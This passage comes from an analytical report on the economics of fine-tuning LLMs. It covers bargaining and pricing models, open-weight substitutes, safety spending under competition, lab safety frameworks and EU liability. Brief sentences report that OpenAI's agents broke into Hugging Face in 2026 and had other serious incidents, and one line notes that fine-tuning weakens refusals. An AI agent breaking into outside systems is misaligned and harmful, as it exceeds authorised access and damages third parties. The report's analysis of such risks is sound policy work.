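of the expected harm. If 90% switch and the open-weight model is 90% as harmful, refusal prevents only 19%. If 90% switch but the open-weight model is just 30% as harmful, it prevents 73%.

The value of k depends on the task. Open-weight models nearly match closed ones on many everyday jobs, so refusing to let customers tune a model like GPT-4.1 probably prevents little deliberate harm. On Terminal-Bench Science, though, the best open-weight model in Amazon's comparison scored about half as high as Fable 5.2. That gives a lab a better case for refusing to let customers tune its most capable model, at least until open-weight models catch up, although a science test score is only a rough guide to the harm a model could do.

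The effort involved affects s, because some people would give up if they had to arrange the chips themselves. Services such as Tinker spare honest companies that work, but they spare dishonest customers too, so fewer of them give up.

A hosted service has account and payment records and some chance of noticing suspicious behaviour, whereas nobody may be watching a copy that runs on someone's own computer. A provider that can monitor its tuned models may therefore catch a person who, if refused, would have turned to a less visible alternative. In that case k could be greater than 1, and refusal would do more harm than good. This supports approving and monitoring customers rather than letting anyone train anything, because monitoring can miss a careful attacker.

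The displacement argument is strongest for accidental harm. An honest insurer that can't tune GPT-4.1 will probably tune an open-weight model instead, with the same imperfect data. It may choose a model that picks up bad behaviour easily, and it loses the safety tests OpenAI would have run. Domingues and colleagues have published the code for their tests, so a company with technical staff could run them itself, but many won't know that they should.

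Providers could limit this problem by allowing tuning only where open-weight models are already good substitutes. Google's current policy is close to this. It lets customers tune its smaller Flash models but not Gemini 4, and it offers its own cybersecurity version of Flash only to approved customers. Its reasons may be partly commercial, but a lab that cared only about safety could sensibly choose the same policy.

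## How do provider and customer divide the gains from fine-tuning?

A provider that allows fine-tuning only where open-weight models are good substitutes sells to the customers who can most easily refuse its terms. The insurer, one of these customers, would gain about $80,000 a year from better sorting and pay OpenAI $414 in the first year for a tuned GPT-4.1, or about half a percent of the gain. A provider that gets so little has hardly any reason to improve the service.

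Several economic models examine how the two sides share the gains, and how the split affects the work each is willing to do.

### A bargaining game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a provider and a specialist that develop a product together. They start by agreeing on the provider's share of the revenue, d, which leaves the specialist with 1 − d. The provider then builds a general model with performance g. Finally, the specialist decides whether to adapt it, raising its performance by a further s. Each side pays for its own work:

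provider's profit = d × revenue − cost of g

specialist's profit = (1 − d) × revenue − cost of s

The provider and the customer each pay the full cost of their own work but keep only part of the revenue it creates, so both tend to do less of it than a single company that owned the whole business would.

The game can be solved by working backwards from the last move, when the specialist decides how much adaptation pays off, given its share and the general model. The provider can predict this decision when it chooses how good to make the general model. Both sides can therefore bargain over the share knowing what each possible split would lead to.

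### A worked example

This example uses the paper's form for the costs, but the numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose the provider adds g to performance, the specialist adds s, and revenue equals total performance, g + s. The provider's work costs g²/8 and the specialist's costs s²/2, so the same improvement costs the specialist four times as much.

One more unit of performance brings the specialist 1 − d and costs it s, so it stops at s = 1 − d. For the provider, one more unit brings d and costs g/4, so it stops at g = 4d. Substituting these into the profits gives

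provider's profit = d + d²

specialist's profit = 0.5 + 3d − 3.5d²

With an even split, for example, the provider builds a model with performance 2 and the specialist adds 0.5. The provider earns 0.75 and the specialist 1.125.

When the specialist's work is four times as expensive as the provider's, the specialist's profit is highest if the provider takes 3/7 of the revenue, or about 43%. A specialist that could dictate the terms would still give up that much, because the provider would build a worse model for a smaller share. If the provider's work were four times as expensive instead, a provider with all the bargaining power would likewise keep only 57% of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies write iPhone apps and shares the resulting income.

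The paper considers several ways to settle the share. In the example they give these results, if both sides earn nothing without a deal:

| How they settle the share | Provider's share | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit | Product's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist dictates | 43% | 0.61 | 1.14 | 2.29 |
| Equal profits | 62% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.87 |
| Nash bargaining (largest product of the two profits) | 69% | 1.17 | 0.90 | 3.07 |
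| Largest total profit | 80% | 1.44 | 0.66 | 3.40 |
| Provider dictates | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Laufer and colleagues propose these rules as ways to divide profit, not as predictions of what companies will do. Under every rule, the two companies together earn less than a single owner, which would choose g = 4 and s = 1 and earn 2.5. With the best split of revenue, they earn 2.1 in total.

### Adding a free open-weight model

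A specialist can now often use a free open-weight model if it doesn't like the provider's terms. The paper doesn't include this option, but it is easy to add. Suppose the open-weight model has quality q. The specialist keeps all the revenue from it, so it chooses s = 1 and earns q + 0.5. The provider has to offer at least as much:

0.5 + 3d − 3.5d² ≥ q + 0.5

The largest share the specialist will accept is therefore d = (3 + √(9 − 14q)) / 7. If the provider sets the terms, it will ask for that share.

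| Quality of open-weight model | Provider's share | Provider's profit | Provider's investment (g) | Product's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.59 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 3.05 | 3.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 2.52 | 2.89 |
| 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| 0.70 | No deal | 0 | 0 | 1.70 |

As the open-weight model's quality rises from 0 to 0.5, the provider loses about a third of its profit. Above about 0.64, no revenue split satisfies the specialist, because a provider that takes a smaller share also invests less, which leaves the specialist with a larger part of a worse product. Just below that threshold, the provider's model is still more than two and a half times as good as the open-weight one. Because customers keep all the revenue when they use an open-weight model, they can prefer it long before it matches the closed one.

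The last column looks odd because a better free model leads to a worse product. This happens because the provider agrees on the share first and then decides how much to invest for this one specialist. But OpenAI had finished GPT-4.1 before any customer asked to tune it. Suppose the provider has already built a model with performance 3.43 and the open-weight model has quality 0.7. The provider could then take 67% of the revenue, or about 2.5, and the specialist would do as well as with the free model. A deal would remain possible as long as the closed model was better than the free one.

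The original order of moves better fits work the provider does after a sale, such as engineering help, keeping old models running and making new ones tunable. A provider that expects only a small share of the gains has little reason to do that work.

The collapse also depends on the two sides sharing only revenue. A fixed payment can divide the gains without discouraging either side from doing more work. With q at 0.7, the provider could take 80% of revenue and pay the specialist 0.55 up front. The specialist would earn 1.21, slightly more than with the free model, and the provider would keep 0.89. OpenAI's free training tokens in 2024 worked a little like such a payment. The customer can also pay the provider a fixed sum, as with the annual fee for Amazon's Nova Forge. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) similarly find that a provider does best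 by selling committed budgets, which customers spend on tokens priced at marginal cost.

### When does a specialist contribute?

When there are many specialists, Laufer and colleagues let the provider agree on a separate share with each. They call specialists contributors if they improve the model before selling it, free-riders if they sell it unchanged, and abstainers if they don't use it.

Suppose a specialist could bring in $100,000 in revenue by selling a provider's model in a small field without adapting it, and would keep 60%. Launching the product costs $40,000, which the specialist's $60,000 share would cover. If the first $1,000 spent on adapting the model would raise revenue by $2,000, the specialist would keep $1,200 of the increase, so it would invest in adaptation. If that $1,000 would raise revenue by only $1,500, the specialist would keep $900, less than it spent, so it would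 sell the model unchanged.

If launching costs $80,000, the specialist starts with a $20,000 shortfall. It abstains if adaptation doesn't pay. If the first improvements do pay, it has to work out whether more of them would eventually cover the shortfall. For many fields, then, a specialist needs only two facts to decide: whether the unadapted model covers its costs, and whether a little adaptation is worth the money. (This assumes that the return on adaptation doesn't fall at first and then recover.)

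A better general model can turn contributors into free-riders. If a newer model misdirected 4.5% of the insurer's claims without tuning, using tuning to reduce that to 4% would be worth only $10,000 a year. If preparing the data and testing took $20,000 of staff time, the insurer would do better to write instructions for the newer model. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for closing its service.

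Other specialists can also affect the decision. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes an extension of the game in which early specialists tune less to beat later ones.

### Two fees and two competing customers

Few providers take a share of their customers' revenue. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that instead charges separate fees for training and inference and sells to two competing firms, such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters.

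The provider announces its fees, and each firm decides how much data to train on. More data makes a better product, but the firm has to pay the training fee and prepare the data. Preparation can be a large cost. According to a figure the paper cites, Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions. After seeing each other's quality, the firms set their prices. The first firm's demand is

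1 − p₁ + k₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + b(k₁ − k₂)

where p is price and k is quality. The numbers a and b measure how readily buyers switch to the cheaper or better product. Each time a consumer uses a product, the provider also earns an inference fee.

The following results come from putting simple values into the paper's equations. Base quality and a are zero, and computing and data preparation each cost the square of the amount of data.

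| | No quality competition (b = 0) | Some quality competition (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Training fee | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Data each firm trains on | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Inference fee | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Price to consumers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Provider's profit per firm | 0.150 | 0.169 |
| Each firm's profit | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Consumers' gain per firm | 0.045 | 0.057 |

Without quality competition, the provider earns 0.01 from each firm's training and spends 0.01 on the computing, so all its profit comes from inference. Selling training at cost is still worthwhile because better products attract more consumers, which increases demand for inference.

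When buyers compare the quality of two firms' products, each firm does more fine-tuning to avoid losing customers to the other. The provider can then charge more than twice as much for fine-tuning. Both firms improve by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. Consumers get better products at about the same price, and the provider takes some of the firms' profit.

### Which policies help whom?

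Qian and colleagues use the model to compare policies. A government could make prices easier to compare, stop companies from exaggerating what their AI products can do, or pay for some of the computing. Beijing covers up to 30% of firms' computing costs, and Shenzhen up to 50%.

| Policy | Consumers | Provider | Competing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain if computing or data costs are high, lose if they are low | Loses if quality competition is strong, otherwise gains | May gain |
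| More quality competition | Gain | Gains | Lose |
| Computing subsidy | Gain | Gains | Lose if computing costs are high, otherwise gain |

Price competition can harm consumers because firms that earn less on each sale have less reason to improve their products. The provider partly offsets this by reducing its training fee. When computing and data are cheap, however, the firms' cutbacks have a larger effect, and consumers lose more from lower quality than they gain from lower prices. When computing and data are expensive, consumers benefit overall.

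The subsidy goes to the provider, but some of it reaches consumers through cheaper training and better products. Consumers gain more than the subsidy costs the public only if computing and data costs are fairly low and the subsidy isn't too large. A natural fall in computing costs has similar effects, so cheaper chips can leave competing firms worse off. This is because the firms train more to keep up with each other, and the provider may raise its inference fee as demand grows.

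A subsidy paid to customers may have worse results than a computing subsidy. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a payment that lowers a company's cost each time it uses a model. In some cases the provider makes the model harder to adapt and raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before. The difference probably arises partly because a computing subsidy directly lowers the cost of training.

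### Why challengers opened and OpenAI closed

In the bargaining game, a company with a weaker general model has good reason to invite customization. If improving the general model is expensive and customers can improve it cheaply for their own uses, the provider earns more by leaving the improvement to them and letting them keep much of the gain. Microsoft, for example, might have struggled to give every customer at once the gain that Optimizely got from tuning.

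The game also helps explain why deep customization has moved towards individual contracts. A self-serve price is the same for an insurer that gains $80,000 and a company that gains $10 million from the same number of tokens. In a negotiated deal, the provider can ask the second company for much more. Microsoft can do this with its licensed weights, and OpenAI could do so with any customers it still trains models for. Neither company has published enough contract prices to show how much of the gain it takes.

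OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service partly fits the theory. Better standard models made tuning less worthwhile for some customers, and better open-weight models limited what OpenAI could charge the rest. A provider in this position would invest less in the service, and Sawers reports that OpenAI told developers it would add no new models or features during the wind-down.

But the model with two fees doesn't predict that a provider will close its service. As computing becomes more expensive, the provider raises the training fee and customers buy less training, but they always buy some. The model leaves out two costs that OpenAI faced: the fixed cost of maintaining a tuning platform and the cost of serving private models.

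None of these models describes several unequal providers competing for the same customers. The models by Qian and colleagues and by Laufer and colleagues each have only one provider. Simply adding more can produce an unrealistic result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a model of safety spending in supply chains, notes that competition would reduce rival providers' profits to zero if matching them with customers were easy. Real providers differ in quality, reputation and contracts, so a model of the 2026 market would have to include those differences to explain why Google expanded tuning while OpenAI withdrew it.

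### Chips and staff with better uses

In the worked example, the provider accepts any profitable deal. A company that could earn more by using its chips and engineers for other work would refuse some of those deals.

Suppose the provider could earn 1.20 by using the same resources for its standard model. With no useful open-weight model available, tuning earns 1.59, so the provider offers it. Once the open-weight model's quality reaches about 0.38, tuning earns less than 1.20 and the provider stops. A provider with idle resources would continue until that quality reached 0.64. Between those two levels, companies with the same customers and tuning technology can make opposite decisions if only one has idle resources.

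This could help explain OpenAI's closure even if chips were not its main problem, because engineers' time also counts.

### When the provider becomes a competitor

The models also assume that the provider stays out of its customers' markets. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) studies a provider that sells its model to app makers and also has its own app. Such a provider can gain by giving rival apps slower service or fewer features.

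Suppose the provider earns $2 a month from each user of a rival's app and $20 from each user of its own, after costs. If it gives the rival worse service and 1,000 users leave the rival's app, the provider loses $2,000 a month. It earns more overall if more than 100 of them move to its own app. The incentive to degrade a rival's service is stronger when the provider's own app has a high profit margin, and weaker when access fees are high or rivals can easily switch to another supplier. Besanson notes that a product built around one provider's tuning service is especially hard to move to another.

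Fine-tuning is one of the features a provider could withhold from a competitor. OpenAI trained a model for Harvey, a legal AI company, in 2024, and now sells a version of ChatGPT to financial companies. If OpenAI entered the legal market too, further help for Harvey would strengthen a competitor. In an April 2026 comparison, Besanson rates Google and OpenAI as having the strongest incentives to disadvantage rivals. He also identifies a raised risk at Anthropic in coding, where Claude Code competes with products that use the same models. Several inputs are Besanson's own judgements, so the ratings are a starting point for investigation, not evidence of misconduct.

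OpenAI's withdrawal is weak evidence for this theory because it also affected customers that don't compete with OpenAI, such as an insurer sorting its own claims. But a general withdrawal can favour the provider, which can still train models for its own products.

### Lock-in and broken expectations

In the bargaining game, the two sides agree on fixed terms before the specialist does its work. OpenAI's customers had less certainty because they could train a model and then learn that it would shut down sooner than they expected. If a specialist expects to use its tuned model for only half as long as it would like, its work brings in half as much. In the example, it chooses s = (1 − d)/2, half as much adaptation as before.

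A provider that keeps tuned models running longer can get its customers to put more work into them. In February 2026 Microsoft set a shutdown date of 31 March 2027 for tuned versions of GPT-4o on its platform, eleven weeks after OpenAI's. The extra weeks help a little, but a customer planning a multi-year project would want a much longer commitment or weights it can keep.

Lock-in can also make a provider more generous. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a customer learns to adapt a provider's model by working with it, which makes that model cheaper to keep using when a rival arrives. The provider chooses its fee and its openness, meaning the amount of information, tools and rights it releases to help customers adapt the model. Openness attracts customers now but makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. The numbers below follow from the paper's equations and the settings of one of its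 illustrations, where openness has a maximum of 1.5.

| How much learning helps | Provider's fee | Openness | Does the customer stay? | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little (0.10) | 2.50 | 1.50 | No | 7.81 |
| More (0.20) | 2.50 | 0.33 | Yes | 7.92 |
| A lot (0.25) | 0.50 | 1.29 | Yes | 9.00 |

When learning helps only a little, the provider makes its model fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. When learning helps more, the provider can keep the customer by restricting openness. When it helps a lot, the provider cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model more and becomes less likely to leave, and the provider can then be more open.

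Tuning a closed model seems to help a provider keep its customers, since they can't take the tuned weights to a rival. Lock-in alone therefore makes OpenAI's decision harder to explain. OpenAI let customers go, as in the table's top row, but made adaptation harder instead of easier. One possible reason is that the lock-in was weaker than it looked, since customers can reuse their examples and graders with another model. Xu and colleagues find that a provider has more trouble keeping customers who can take their experience with them.

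## Does competition make providers spend less on safety?

A provider that keeps only part of the gains from a better model also keeps only part of the gains from a safer one. In a competitive market, a provider that spends time and money on safety may also lose to one that doesn't. How serious this risk is depends largely on who pays when something goes wrong.

### The race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity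 between the teams.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when s·e/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ ÷ (e·n)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

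Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster for the same values of µ and e:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, having more teams makes it more likely that a strong, careful one wins.

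In a newer race model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, each company also spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies enter, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad on average, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. One company can improve the outcome by convincingly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

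Neither race model describes the sale of fine-tuning very well. Google, Microsoft and Together AI can all sell it at once, and none of them wins the market permanently by being first. Customers who get a bad tuned model can complain, stop paying or go elsewhere, but the race models don't include customers. The race argument better fits the development of the strongest general AI models. It still matters for fine-tuning, because customers who tune a model start from whatever safety training the provider gave it.

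### When customers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, examines an ordinary commercial setting in which one provider sells AI access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays a penalty or loses some of its reputation, while the provider pays nothing directly.

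The provider moves first and decides how much safety data to train its model on. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee. After that, the firms decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally they compete for consumers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model. The constant a covers production and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, which falls as n grows, and β determines how fast. With β = 1, doubling the data halves this cost.

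The paper gives no dollar figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose there are ten firms, β is 1, and avoidable accidents reduce a firm's profit by $100,000/n, with n in thousands of examples. A thousand examples cost $1,000. In thousands of dollars, the firm wants to minimize

100/n + n

which it does at n = 10. It then spends $10,000 on safety data and loses another $10,000 to accidents.

When accidents raise a firm's costs, it sells less, and much of the profit it loses goes to its rivals. If the firms' products are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), rivals gain three-quarters of the profit it loses. The industry loses only $25,000/n, so its total profit would be highest at n = 5. Each firm therefore uses twice as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit, partly to take customers from the others.

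The table shows how this changes with the number of firms, in thousands of examples behind each firm's model.

| Competing firms | What firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.7 |

"Overspending" here mostly benefits consumers, who gain from the firms' lower costs. But the first column falls as the number of firms rises, because each firm sells less and so has less to gain from making every sale safer. Competition can therefore make firms spend more than they would collectively prefer and still leave each firm's model less safe than in a market with fewer firms.

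### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's safety data is less relevant to any one firm than the firm's own, but it helps all of them at once. Suppose that x thousand general examples are worth √x thousand of a firm's own and cost the same. If the provider spends $25,000, each firm needs 5,000 fewer examples. The ten firms save $50,000 between them, and no other amount of provider spending would give a larger saving after costs. (This ignores the safety training the model already had.)

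The provider negotiates fees with each firm separately, after it has spent the money. If it has the same bargaining power as the firms, it gets half of what they save. Spending $25,000 would bring in $25,000 in extra fees, so the provider would only break even. It does best by spending $6,250, which saves the firms $25,000 and brings the provider $12,500 in fees. All ten firms would gain if they paid it together to do more, but a firm that paid alone would also make its rivals' models safer.

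How the provider charges also matters. A higher price per token makes firms sell less, while a subscription doesn't. In this example, a provider that charged by the token would spend about a third less on safety than one that charged a subscription.

In this example, though, the provider's low spending doesn't make the finished models less safe. Each firm still wants the equivalent of 10,000 examples and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. Safety costs more than it needs to, because ten firms separately buy what the provider could have bought once.

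This only works if firms can train the model themselves. Tsoy doesn't consider a provider that refuses fine-tuning, but setting the firms' own data to zero in the equations models one. The provider knows that its customers can't add their own data, so it spends much more, about $39,700. Even so, each firm ends up with the equivalent of only 6,300 examples, and its losses from avoidable accidents rise from $10,000 to about $15,900. A provider that closes fine-tuning may have to do more safety work itself and still leave customers with more errors.

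The result holds for customers who fine-tune a model to avoid mistakes that cost them money. When customers fine-tune for other reasons, ending access to fine-tuning could make the model safer, because fine-tuning can weaken its refusals.

### Rival providers and open-weight models

In Tsoy's economic model, competition from a rival provider or an open-weight model lowers a provider's fee but doesn't change its safety spending. Suppose access to a model is worth $100,000 to a firm that has no alternative, and the provider gets half. If extra safety training raises the value to $110,000, the fee rises from $50,000 to $55,000. Now suppose the firm could get $60,000 of value from an open-weight model. The firm and the provider then have only $40,000 of added value to split, so the fee is $20,000. The same safety training raises it to $25,000, which is the same $5,000 increase as before.

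Adding an open-weight model to *Fine-Tuning Games*, by contrast, made the provider invest less, because the two sides agreed on revenue shares before the provider did its work. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider does its safety work before it negotiates, which seems closer to how labs train their general models.

Lower fees can still drive a provider out of the market if they no longer cover what it spends on safety. A provider with many customers faces less of this risk because it can spread the cost among them. A firm that switches to an open-weight model loses the provider's contribution and has to buy all its safety data itself. In the example, the firm would still buy 10,000 pieces of safety data. If a closed provider would have supplied more than that, the switch leaves the firm with a less safe model.

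Tsoy's model covers routine errors, such as bad advice or offensive language, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main version also puts all accident costs on the firms that buy access. If an accident hurts someone who can't make the firm pay, the firm doesn't take that harm into account. An appendix includes such harm when calculating what would be best for society, but this doesn't change what the firms choose to spend. The model's fairly encouraging results therefore don't apply to the disasters that worry Armstrong and colleagues.

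### How safety demands can help new companies

All the firms in Tsoy's model have the same accident costs, but a well-known provider may have more to lose from a scandal than a small one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how this difference can help new companies enter the market.

In their model, an established company and a new one train on data that they can label for performance or for safety. The two goals partly conflict. For example, an AI trained to be cautious may hedge too much to be useful. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it has to label more of its data for safety, which causes a loss of performance that even unlimited data can't remove. The new company can label everything for performance, so it needs only enough data to bring its error below that loss.

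If G is the established company's performance loss and it has unlimited data, the amount of data the new company needs grows in proportion to

G^(−1/ν)

where ν measures how quickly error falls as data increases. Jagadeesan and colleagues use 0.34, an estimate from real language models. At that value, halving G makes the new company collect about 7.7 times as much data. Better methods for making a model safe without making it less useful would therefore protect established companies from new rivals.

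The established company's advantage also shrinks when its data is large but limited. Over a middle range, it needs 16 times as much data to make the new company collect about eight times as much as it otherwise would. Beyond a certain point, more data hardly helps the established company.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, users always choose the best-performing product and ignore its safety. Safety matters only because a company that falls below its required level damages its reputation. They conclude that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies could increase competition, but that the new companies would be less safe.

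Fine-tuning gives a small provider a similar opportunity. Thinking Machines Lab can attract customers with Tinker's easy access, while a larger lab may hesitate because one bad model could damage its reputation. But Google and Microsoft also have reputations to protect, and both sell fine-tuning. Differences in reputation therefore can't explain much of why some of the largest providers sell it and others don't.

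### What labs promise if a rival takes more risk

The leading labs have each made some of their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks of severe harm. When OpenAI announced the current version in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

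This clause relies on the argument that refusing to give dangerous help prevents less harm if people can get it elsewhere. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and how much risk an adjustment would add, and it then has a commercial reason to match the rival.

The framework was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI applied it to its new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite its safety rules, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The article puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much computing a less careful rival could save.

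Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

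Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. These promises apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay if necessary. Neither promise applies if a rival releases such a model without good safeguards, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

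The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower an existing standard within limits, whereas Anthropic has removed the standard from its binding promises and will restore it if other developers behave well. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could always revise its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that earlier versions warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about these limits is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

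These clauses are good evidence that the labs expect competition to put pressure on safety, but they don't show how often a lab has given in to it. They also concern catastrophic risks, so they have little bearing on whether a provider lets an insurer tune a small model to sort claims.

OpenAI has also acted against its competitive interest at least once. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said this hurt it competitively. A simple race model would not predict this, though OpenAI paused only after serious incidents with its own agents.

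OpenAI has since asked its rivals to accept common limits. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about a joint voluntary pause. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect this from a company that prefers a slower race but doesn't want to slow down alone.

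As part of the proposal, OpenAI decided to publish how well its models predict text over time, to help create a common measure of progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab makes the race more dangerous by telling rivals about its capabilities, so publishing these figures is risky if the labs never reach an agreement. But the labs can't enforce a shared limit without a way to tell who has reached it, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder.

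### Do buyers reward safety?

If buyers reliably paid more for safer models or left providers after an accident, competition would push providers to improve safety. There is very little measured evidence that buyers do either. The available evidence is mainly events with several possible explanations.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a serious incident does not always drive customers away. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Demand was still high enough in September for OpenAI to pause new $200 subscriptions, but by then it had released Astra, a much better model. Some customers may have left over the break-in while a larger number joined for Astra, and OpenAI has published no figures that separate the two effects.

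The evidence that buyers dislike unnecessary refusals is slightly better. Anthropic presented its September 2026 changes to safeguards as a response to customer feedback, but it didn't say how many customers had left or reduced their spending. The changes also came from more accurate filters, so they don't show that Anthropic accepted more risk to please its customers.

Prices don't settle the question either. Nagle and Yue suggested brand trust as one reason customers pay more for closed models. That trust could include confidence in a model's safety, but it could equally be confidence in reliable service or a familiar contract.

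A provider could measure how much business it loses by refusing requests if it changed one safeguard for a random group of customers, kept price and quality the same, and compared how many stayed. The reward for preventing rare accidents would be much harder to measure, because most customers never find out that an accident was prevented.

### Which failures does a market punish?

Without better data on buyers, the most useful guide is who bears the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs F and prevents expected harm H, and a share r of that harm would fall on the buyer. A buyer who cares only about its own costs will pay for the safeguard if

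r·H > F

Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm. If the buyer would bear all of that harm, the safeguard is clearly worth buying. If the buyer would bear only a tenth of it, the safeguard saves them just $2,000, so they won't pay for it, although society would gain $15,000.

For the insurer's misdirected claims, r is close to 1. Each mistake wastes $10 of a handler's time, and the insurer can count the mistakes and compare suppliers. Providers have a good commercial reason to reduce these errors, and competition probably helps. The same applies to leaks of the insurer's own data and to a chatbot that embarrasses it in public.

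When a model helps someone attack a stranger's computer or make a weapon, r is close to 0. That person may even prefer a provider with weaker safeguards, and honest customers mainly notice the inconvenience of stronger ones. Brundage argues in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* that the market might deal with such risks if companies had to bear the costs they impose on the world, but they currently don't. A provider's reputation may suffer after a disaster, but its lost sales could be tiny compared with the damage.

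Many failures of tuned models fall between these extremes. If the insurer's model wrongly sends honest claims to fraud investigators, policyholders wait longer for their money. Some complain or switch insurers, but the insurer may never hear from those who don't know why their claims took so long. It might even save money by paying later. In that case, the insurer has little reason to ask for a safer model, and its provider has little reason to offer one.

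## How do law and liability change what providers permit?

If an insurer's fine-tuned model sends honest claims to fraud investigators, the insurer and its provider may both have little reason to fix it. A law can change that by making one of them legally responsible for the model. This gives the provider a reason to refuse fine-tuning if it is the one responsible, or makes fine-tuning riskier to buy if the customer is. So far, European and American laws on general-purpose models put almost no duties on ordinary fine-tuning customers and leave much of the rest to contracts and ordinary liability law.

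### When does a customer become a provider?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when companies that modify someone else's model take on these duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) considers that they do so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for serious harm across the EU market. As a guide, the Commission counts modifications that use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

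A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying it would be 2.4 × 10²³. The insurer trains on 5,000 claims of 410 tokens each, three times over, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. It would have to do roughly 800,000 times as much training to become a provider.

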